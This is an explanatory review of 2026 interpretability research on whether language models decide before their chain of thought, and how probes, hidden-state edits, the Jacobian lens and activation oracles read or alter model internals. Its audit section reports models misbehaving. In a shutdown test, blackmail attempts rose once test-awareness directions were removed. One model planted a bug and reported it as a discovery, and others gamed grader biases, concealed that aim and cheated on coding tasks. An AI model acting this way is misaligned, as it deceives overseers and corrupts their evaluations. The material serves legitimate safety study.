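Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They used the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict the answer the model gave after its reasoning. The last column below shows how many percentage points the reasoning added to each model's accuracy.

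| Task | AUC before reasoning, five models | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help most, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while writing. Gemma 2 9B fits this explanation less well. It gained the most from reasoning on the logic questions, 24 points, but also had the highest AUC on them, 0.878, so reasoning can be useful even when the answer is fairly predictable beforehand. Perhaps a badly placed decision threshold hurt its direct answers, as with the small model that answered YES 1,200 times.

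*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A logistic-regression probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, so a fair number of predictions may have reversed.

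A high AUC at this point may partly reflect the text of the prompt. Some prompts in one test set, When2Call, list no tools, and a model with no tools will rarely try to call one. The researchers built the other test set, BFCL, from one collection of requests that the tools could handle and another in which the tools didn't match the request. A probe that only detected the mismatch would predict the decision very well. It would help to know how well a classifier could predict the decision from the text of the request and the tool list alone.

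### Answers that form late

The results for arithmetic are very different. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters solve 200 school word problems, stopping them after each step to ask for the answer. Another version gave the models the beginning of a correct worked solution to each of 100 problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

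| Stopped after | Own reasoning, 3B | Own reasoning, 7B | Supplied solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Step 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Step 2 | 14 | 8 | 27 |
| Step 3 | 27 | 14 | 53 |
| Step 4 | 24 | 16 | 77 |
| Complete chain | 56 | 49 | 99 |

Garcia divides the accuracy after one step by the final accuracy to get an early commitment ratio. It was 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger, so few of the eventually correct answers were available after a single step. A probe might have found traces of an answer that the models couldn't yet produce. But the reasoning on these problems wasn't only a justification for an answer already reached, since the models could solve hardly any of them without it. Early-stopped answers to exam questions include more lucky guesses, because those questions have only four options.

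*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B decided late in its reasoning on a task without arithmetic. The model read part of a conversation among several people and decided whether an assistant should speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. A classifier that saw only the text predicted the model's decision with an AUC of 0.631. Probes on the hidden states a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning reached 0.64 to 0.68, not significantly better than the text classifier. At the end of the reasoning, the probe AUC was 0.976.

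The same method can detect an early decision. After the researchers trained the model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUC of 0.997. In the reasoning version, before the reasoning began, another probe could tell about half the time which of five kinds of gap the conversation contained, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. The hidden states apparently contained information about the kind of gap well before the model's decision became readable.

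The study covers only 196 conversations and took no readings between the 75% point and the end, so the decision could have formed at any time in the last quarter. With full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, the probe did find a modest early signal that the text alone didn't explain. Still, Mendi and Bent give the clearest example of why a text-only baseline matters, because without it an AUC of 0.66 before the reasoning might have been mistaken for a weak early decision.

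### The option about to be written

A model that compares several options in writing has to name them. Just before it writes "Paris", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that word, even if the model goes on to reject Paris. A probe trained to find the final answer could therefore be detecting the next word instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) raises this objection to studies that treat an answer a probe can find as one the model has decided on.

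As a control, they trained two probes of the same design on the same hidden states, one to predict the option the text will name next and the other to predict the final answer. They used artificial reasoning problems and took the hidden states at the token just before the model first named a wrong option, provided it hadn't yet named the right one. They kept only problems the model went on to answer correctly, so the next option and the final answer always differed. Accuracies are in percent, with the guessing rate in brackets.

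| Model | Option named next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) |

The guessing rates differ because the next option is never the right one. With *K* candidates, a probe that learned only to avoid the right answer would guess the next option correctly 1/(*K* − 1) of the time, instead of 1/*K*. Han and colleagues subtract the average guessing rate from each accuracy and call the difference the emission gap:

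gap = [accuracy(next) − 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy(final) − 1/*K*].

For Qwen3.5-4B this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. A probe for the final answer alone would have seemed highly accurate at some positions. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. It fell back to 39% two tokens after the answer appeared.

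The researchers checked that the final-answer probe wasn't too weak by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of the signal's full strength, accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B rose to 32%. This rules out a strong signal of that form, but the model could still have represented the answer in a different form.

Han and colleagues also report a case that goes against their objection. They gave Qwen3-8B ordinary MMLU questions with its reasoning turned on, and used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe predicted the final answer 63 percentage points above baseline, and the option named next 23 points above its own baseline. Even before the text had mentioned any option, the probe predicted the final answer 40 points above baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually followed the model, giving the model's answer 80% of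 the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

The two experiments differ in the task, the model, the probe and the positions. An attempt to vary the model and the task separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly, so nobody knows yet which difference matters. The task is an obvious candidate, because many MMLU questions can be answered without working through them, while the artificial problems can't.

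The objection is most serious for readings taken just before an answer appears. The rise to 0.976 in the conversation study comes at the end of the reasoning, just before the model outputs its decision, so the probe may be reading the coming output. The objection doesn't apply to the flat stretch before the rise. It also doesn't apply to the early readings for tool decisions, because a reasoning model usually begins with something like "The user is asking" rather than the name of a tool.

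### Whether the model has committed

To show that a model has committed to an answer, researchers need evidence that the answer stays the same as the reasoning continues. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three reasoning models after every sentence and recorded *p*ᵢ, the model's confidence in its leading answer after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁. If confidence after the first five sentences were 0.30, 0.34, 0.31, 0.90 and 0.94, the boundary would be the fourth sentence, where confidence rose by 0.59.

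Real chains looked much like this. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The answer seems to appear in one step more often than gradually. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions. After the boundary, the models often wrote that they should double-check or reconsider, but their leading answer almost never changed.

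Scalena and colleagues excluded every chain where the model was already right without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so their result doesn't come from easy questions. This exclusion may also explain why they found that the type of model mattered more than the difficulty of the question, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty.

Confidence alone is a poor sign of commitment. In many chains, the model favored temporary guesses before the boundary, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned them. The boundary is also easier to identify once the whole chain is available. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to tell temporary guesses from final ones as the model writes. Using these probes to stop early could shorten the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, though on one set of problems the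 probe for Gemma 4 signaled a final guess too early in 16% of chains.

The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. But the comparison isn't quite even, because in the first case the model could still read the whole correct derivation, while in the second it had only the damaged part and no chance to continue and notice the error.

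This is the best evidence so far that models commit to an answer before they stop reasoning. It applies to the continuation the model actually wrote. A stricter test would restart the model many times from the same point and count how often it ended with the same answer.

Cox and colleagues show that an answer can be predictable before the reasoning is written and still change if the reasoning is altered. On the anachronism questions, where the AUC before reasoning was almost perfect, they replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. More than half of the answers changed in every model. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis usually had much less effect, changing at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The answer was therefore present beforehand and would probably have stayed the same without the contrary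 text.

Part of this may be copying. Garcia gave models correct worked solutions that ended with a wrong final line, such as "The answer is 25" when the steps gave 24. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong number in all 200 cases, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 1 of 100. A small model that changes its answer after reading misleading text may therefore not have followed the argument.

### Whether the reasoning is only a justification

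Esakkiraja and colleagues tried to change the tool decisions directly, much as Lindsey injected concepts. They took the average hidden state before reasoning for requests that led to a tool call and subtracted the average for requests that didn't. Adding this difference pushes the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it pushes the model away from calling one. These are the percentages of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 requests in each cell.

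| Model and test set | Call prevented | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, When2Call | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, BFCL | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

According to the paper's summary, the pushes changed 7% to 79% of decisions, though one of the weakest changed only 3%. In a control test, pushing along an unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false questions, changed no decisions. The original direction therefore has something to do with calling tools.

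In one example, the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Normally Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song. When pushed, it wrote that the tool was only for volume but that this might be what the user wanted, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of the 62 calls that the push induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of these the reasoning relied on invented facts or intentions. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalizes a decision instead of producing it.

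The experiment doesn't quite show that the decision came before the reasoning. The researchers computed the direction from hidden states before the reasoning, but they applied the push throughout, including while the model was writing. The push could therefore have changed the decision by changing the reasoning, sentence by sentence. The results without reasoning suggest this. If the decision came first and the text merely defended it, the same push should work about as well when the model writes no reasoning. It worked less well in every case, although this may be partly because a model that writes less receives the push at fewer tokens.

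Cox and colleagues also continued their edits during the reasoning. When an edit produced a wrong answer, they found two patterns. Sometimes the model made up a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned correctly from it. Sometimes it stated true premises and gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Only the second pattern shows an answer that didn't depend on the written reasoning, because in the first the false premise may have led to the answer. Their edits rarely changed the answer in a reasoning model, unlike in the chat models.

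Removing the reasoning is a more direct test, but it can have effects of its own. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B in the conversation study chose to speak almost every time, including in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Mendi and Bent found that cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format rather than from losing the content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards the original ones, so the content did have a modest influence.

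Researchers could test the tool decisions by giving an unedited copy of the model the text written under the push, without the final sentences that announce the call. If the copy also set the volume to 100, the written argument would be enough to produce the decision. If it declined to play the song, the push must have worked at least partly outside the text.

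## Changing a hidden state to see whether the answer changes

Reading a hidden state can't show whether the model uses the information in it, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" standard for beliefs requires an intervention. An intervention edits the hidden state while keeping the prompt and parameters the same, so any difference in the output comes from the edit.

Almost any large change to a hidden state will affect the answer. An edit is informative only if it affects the answer more than other edits of the same size, or if it produces a specific new answer that the researchers predicted.

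### Four kinds of edit

Most edits work along a direction *r*, a pattern of numbers that researchers think represents one piece of information. If *r* has length 1 and *b* is a reference point, such as the midpoint between two hidden states, then a hidden state *h* has the coordinate

*c* = *r* · (*h* − *b*)

along that direction. Adding turns *h* into *h* + α*r*, as when Lindsey injected "bread". Deleting gives *h* − *cr*, which moves the coordinate to zero. Reversing gives *h* − 2*cr*, which moves it equally far to the other side. Swapping uses two directions, such as those for "spider" and "ant", and exchanges their coordinates.

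| Edit | Example | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 3 becomes 5 | An unrelated direction added at the same strength |
| Deleting | 3 becomes 0 | A random change of length 3 |
| Reversing | 3 becomes −3 | A random change of length 6 |
| Swapping | 5 and 1 become 1 and 5 | Other items from the same category, each with its own predicted answer |

Random changes are necessary controls, but they are a weak test because a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents. A meaningful but unrelated direction is a harder test. Esakkiraja and colleagues used one from true-or-false questions as a control when they steered a model's tool decisions. A swap has a built-in control, because random damage might stop a model from saying that spiders have eight legs but would rarely make it give the right number for the animal the researchers swapped in.

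### The Jacobian lens

Researchers need a direction for each concept to swap one for another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a method they call the Jacobian lens to derive a direction for every token in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models.

Suppose that adding 0.01 to one number in a middle layer's hidden state raises some number in the last layer's hidden state by 0.02. The rate of change is then 2. A Jacobian is a table of these rates for every pair of numbers. The researchers computed it for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged the results:

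*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, token *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The condition *t*′ ≥ *t* means that the average includes effects on the current token's output and on the output at later tokens. Each layer has its own *J*. To read a hidden state *h*, the researchers multiply it by *J*, rescale it, and apply *W*, the table that normally turns the last hidden state into logits:

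scores = *W* · rescale(*Jh*).

The highest-scoring words are the ones this hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. The row of *WJ* for "spider" is the direction for "spider" at that layer.

The averaging matters because a change can affect the output for reasons specific to one text. In a passage about counting legs, a push towards "spider" might mainly raise the probability of "eight". Across a thousand unrelated texts, such effects should mostly cancel, leaving a general tendency to mention spiders.

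Omitting *J* gives an older method called the logit lens, which Lederman and Mahowald used to find a hidden "yes" in models that denied an injection. The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same format as the last one. The two lenses give similar results in the late layers, but the Jacobian lens produces sensible words from an earlier layer onward. In roughly the first third of the layers, neither produces many.

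Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a hidden state that they can build from a few of these directions, usually up to 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. They compare it to the global workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

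### From a spider to an ant

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer it, a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every token, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6.

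They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to the predicted one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A planned word can also affect the words before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the hidden state made the line end in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been choosing its words to suit the planned ending.

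The spider swap might have worked only because the direction for "spider" partly contained "8" and the one for "ant" partly contained "6", in which case the edit would have inserted a new answer. To test this, the researchers compared it with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect at earlier layers, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model used the animal to find the number.

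Arithmetic is a better test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same inserted number led to two different answers, so the later layers were calculating with it rather than repeating it. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, and the researchers conclude that the model does the first addition outside the J-space.

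The lens also showed arithmetic that did not appear in the text the model was writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively higher layers. The researchers did not edit the hidden state to check whether the model used the nine to reach seven. The model may not have been calculating deliberately, since mentioning an expression without asking the model to think about it had nearly the same effect.

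In another test, the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, the edit succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none with number words. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the edit.

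### Present in the lens but not in use

The lens can show information that the model isn't using for its current task. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the lens showed "Spanish". After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often for all the tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it.

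Conversely, an empty lens reading doesn't show that a model lacks information, or even that it isn't using it. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines in the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

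Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active word directions at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that they wouldn't delete its answer. Under the heaviest version of this edit, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and open trivia questions fell below that of the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5. But the model classified sentiment, judged grammar, copied answers out of a passage and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before.

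The contrast between trivia and multiple-choice exams resembles the difference between recall and recognition in people, though the questions also differ in other ways. The model's performance on school mathematics was much more robust when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the hidden state no longer having to hold a step once the model has written it down.

### What the audits found

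In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "survival" and "murder", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

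This suggests that recognizing the test was one reason for the model's good behavior. It can't have been the only one, since the model still declined in 93% of cases. The comparison was with an unedited model, so removing a similar number of unrelated words might also have led to some blackmail. The unedited model never attempted blackmail even though "leverage" and "murder" were in its lens, so these words are poor evidence of what it intended to do.

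Another experiment had a better comparison because it made the same edit to a model without the training being studied. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Its dishonesty score on tasks without interruptions fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but left the model without this training at 0.25, so general damage from the edit probably doesn't explain the rise. In a second test, the edit raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the other model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so general damage may explain part of the trained model's rise in that test.

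Most of the other audit findings come from reading the model's hidden states without editing them. Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them in its reply, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". After failing to find a software bug, Opus 4.6 decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its text.

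The researchers also examined two models that earlier teams had trained to misbehave. One exploited supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed this aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even for "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model, or for this model when the researchers used the logit lens instead. But an investigator who didn't know the secret would have had to pick them out of a list mostly about chatbots.

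The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared when it began to answer ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat, before it learned to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect those documents.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that checking the J-space is enough to catch misbehavior. A well-practised trick might bypass it, as the line breaks did. The lens covers only single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black", though swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with an extended version could change the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together whether or not the model has connected them. The researchers can't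 make sense of some readings.

### Outside checks

Few outsiders have tested these results so far. Anthropic invited comments from several experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes how they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to those questions. This exchange provided useful criticism but did not replicate the results.

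Outsiders can repeat the experiments only on open models, for which Anthropic has released the code and an interactive version. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on one of these models. Earlier work also supports the basic idea. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the unstated step in two-step questions, and changed the answers by editing that step.

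### Reversing a request and deleting it

Wei and colleagues studied the simpler question of how a model retrieves one stored fact instead of another. They compared the hidden states at the end of two separate questions, such as "Which continent is Kenya in?" and "Which continent is China in?" They took the difference between the two states and removed the part that distinguished the continents, along with a direction for choosing between two records supplied in a prompt. The remaining direction represented which country the question was about.

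The test used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and 24 new pairs of countries, with two wordings of each question. The model favored the right continent in all 96 cases. The direction correctly showed which country each question named from the first of the model's 36 layers. But deleting or reversing it damaged the answers no more than random changes did until layer 28, and more from there onwards. So for most of the layers, the information was readable but had no detectable effect on the answer.

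The researchers had used other countries to decide beforehand to edit layer 32 and measure the effect on the answer and on layer 36. They reported how much larger the loss was, on average, than the loss from the most damaging of eight random changes of the same length. The brackets below give 95% intervals.

| Edit | Loss in answer margin | Loss in continent score at layer 36 | Answers switched |
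|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.4 (1.7 to 3.0) | 1,103 (−62 to 2,134) | 0 of 96 |
| Reversal | 7.2 (5.4 to 8.6) | 6,271 (3,408 to 8,771) | 15 of 96 |

The answer margin is the average log-probability of the tokens in the right continent's name, minus the same average for the other country's continent. The continent score measures how much closer the hidden state is to the average state for the right continent. The two measures use different scales, so their values can't be compared with each other.

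Reversing the direction therefore steered both the answer and the later representation of the fact. Deleting it weakened the answer, but the interval for the effect of deletion on the later representation included zero, and Wei and colleagues accept that their test of whether the direction was necessary failed. Most of that interval is positive, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. When they reanalyzed the same data, deletions at layers 28 to 31 reduced the continent score, but this is weaker evidence because they hadn't chosen those layers in advance.

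The pattern may not hold for other models. In a related task that named two countries in each prompt, Llama had no run of layers where editing the request had a sustained effect.

### Realigning knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo, who had compared probes with multiple-choice answers, also edited hidden states to close the gap between the two. They found a knowledge direction, which predicts the correct option, and a prediction direction, which predicts the option the model will choose. The two often disagree on questions the model gets wrong. The edit keeps the hidden state's coordinate along the knowledge direction and changes its coordinate along the prediction direction to match. If the knowledge direction favors A and the prediction direction favors B, the edited state favors A on both. This made the models' answers more accurate.

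The improvement shows that the prediction direction influences the choice, but not that the model was already using the knowledge direction, because the edit supplied the missing connection between the two directions. As with any trained probe, some of the knowledge may also have come from the labels. A useful control would write the predictions of a classifier that sees only the text of the question into the prediction direction. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would be poor evidence that the model had known the answers.

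### Artificial states and spare copies

A successful swap shows that later layers can use the inserted information, but they may not reach their answers that way in ordinary use. After the spider swap, the prompt still describes an animal that spins webs while the hidden state represents an ant. The model may never enter such a state by itself, and its response could be unusual too. The two answers from the inserted 63 reduce this worry, since the later layers used the number as they would an ordinary intermediate result.

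Researchers can avoid some artificial states by copying a whole hidden state from another question. When Wei and colleagues did this, all 96 answers switched. But the copied state contained the country, the continent and everything else about the other question, so the experiment couldn't show which part mattered. A narrower edit is easier to interpret but more likely to produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

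A failed deletion is ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose two copies of the same information add 4 and 3 to the margin in favor of "Africa". Deleting the first copy leaves 3, so the answer is still "Africa". Reversing it gives −4 + 3 = −1, so the answer switches. The first copy normally contributes to the answer, even though the model can do without it. A reversal can therefore change the answer when a deletion doesn't, and both results can be correct.

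Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. Gurnee and colleagues divided ordinary probe directions for unstated concepts, such as "China", into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they held the J-space coordinates for the original concept at their normal values throughout, the outside part's success rate fell to 6%. Most of its effect apparently came from later layers translating it back into the J-space.

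Deleting information at one layer can fail in the same way if later layers restore it from somewhere else. Researchers can prevent this by deleting the information at many layers and tokens at once, but the larger edit is more likely to damage the answer for unrelated reasons, so it needs to be compared with control edits of the same size.

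## Translating hidden states into words

A verbalizer is a language model that describes the hidden states of another model, the target, in ordinary sentences. Some verbalizers also answer typed questions about those states. Researchers must decide what to look for before training a probe or editing a hidden state, whereas a verbalizer lets them decide less in advance. Verbalizers combine questioning a model with reading the target's internal states, but they add a new source of error, because a verbalizer has knowledge of its own and may answer correctly without using the hidden state.

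### From single words to sentences

The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Like the later Jacobian lens, it produces only a list of separate words.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) can produce whole phrases without extra training. A researcher copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run, where it replaces the state of one token in a new prompt. If the state comes from the name of a country, the new prompt might be "The official currency of X", with the copied state in place of X. The model then continues the sentence.

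### Training a model to answer questions about hidden states

A state from the middle of a network differs from the states that early layers normally process, so Patchscopes often fails. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) dealt with this mismatch by training the verbalizer on hidden states paired with questions and correct answers.

The researchers started with an instruction followed by an ordinary message, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote a reply in character, along with questions and answers about the instruction, such as the question "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The researchers then ran the text through the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and recorded its hidden states at layer 15.

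The verbalizer began as a copy of the target. The researchers put the recorded states at the start of its input, where the numbers for ordinary tokens would go, and added the question. Training on 16,732 such examples made the verbalizer more likely to give the correct answers.

If the verbalizer had always received the states for "Imagine you are a pirate", it could have learned just to recover those words. In some examples, it therefore received only the states for "What color is the sky?" That question doesn't suggest a pirate, so any information about one in those states must have come through the target's attention steps.

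In one test, Pan and colleagues gave the verbalizer the hidden states for a phrase like "players such as LeBron James" and asked which sport he played. Over six kinds of question, the verbalizer was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. The probe figures came from an earlier paper, so the comparison with probes is less reliable.

In a more demanding test, a system prompt (an instruction that users don't see) told the target to pretend to be one of 25 famous scientists. The verbalizer read only the states for the user's messages. GPT-4 then tried to identify the scientist, either from the verbalizer's answers or from the text of the conversation, including the target's replies. It was 18.7 percentage points more accurate with the verbalizer's answers. In one conversation, the target wrote about a codebreaker, which fits either Alan Turing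 or Claude Shannon. The verbalizer mentioned information theory, which correctly pointed to Shannon.

This is good evidence of reading, because the conversation that GPT-4 saw didn't include the scientist's name. But the name was in the target's input, so the test doesn't show that a verbalizer can report facts the target has stored only in its parameters.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a verbalizer that could answer almost any question about a hidden state. They trained their verbalizers, called oracles, on Pan and colleagues' examples and on yes-or-no questions from seven other collections, such as whether a film review is positive. They also used a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle receives the states for up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. They trained each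 oracle on about a million examples.

An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a question mark for each hidden state, and the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Pan and colleagues had replaced the verbalizer's own states with the target's. Karvonen and colleagues add them instead, after the oracle's second layer:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the oracle's own state at a question mark and *v* is the state from the target. Dividing *v* by its length ‖*v*‖ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ makes the addition as long as the state already there. This keeps the strength of the addition the same for states from different layers, whose lengths can vary a good deal.

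The researchers tested the oracles on three kinds of models with planted secrets and on a fourth task about the effects of extra training. In the fourth task, the oracle received the difference between a model's hidden states before and after training on, for example, risky financial advice. Although the prompts were harmless, the oracle's descriptions let an automated auditor identify the subject of the training about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. Across all four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods of reading hidden states, even though they had never trained on states from a model with a secret.

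The oracles are much worse at identifying questions they can't answer. They weren't trained to express doubt and usually give an answer anyway. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) name invented details and vagueness as two of the main problems. They also found that poor yes/no thresholds make oracles look worse than they are. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a task about whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, one had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, but its logit margin had an AUC of 0.83.

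To reduce invented answers, Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. Checking for agreement filters out random guesses well, but it can't remove a guess that the oracle makes every time, for instance because the question suggests it.

Bauer and colleagues also used a language model to write new training questions. It split a target's chain of thought in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer from the hidden states for the first part. With this and several smaller changes, the oracle's score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance and 1 is presumably perfect.

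### Rebuilding a hidden state from its description

Questions about hidden states are hard to pair with correct answers, because nobody knows everything a state contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need such pairs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, which in this method is a few short paragraphs of English.

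The verbalizer turns a hidden state *h* into a description. A second module, the reconstructor, reads the description and produces a list of numbers *ĥ*, its estimate of *h*. Both begin as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. The reconstructor never receives *h*, so it can learn what is special about a particular state only from the description. The researchers measure success by

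error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

fraction explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what the average would give.

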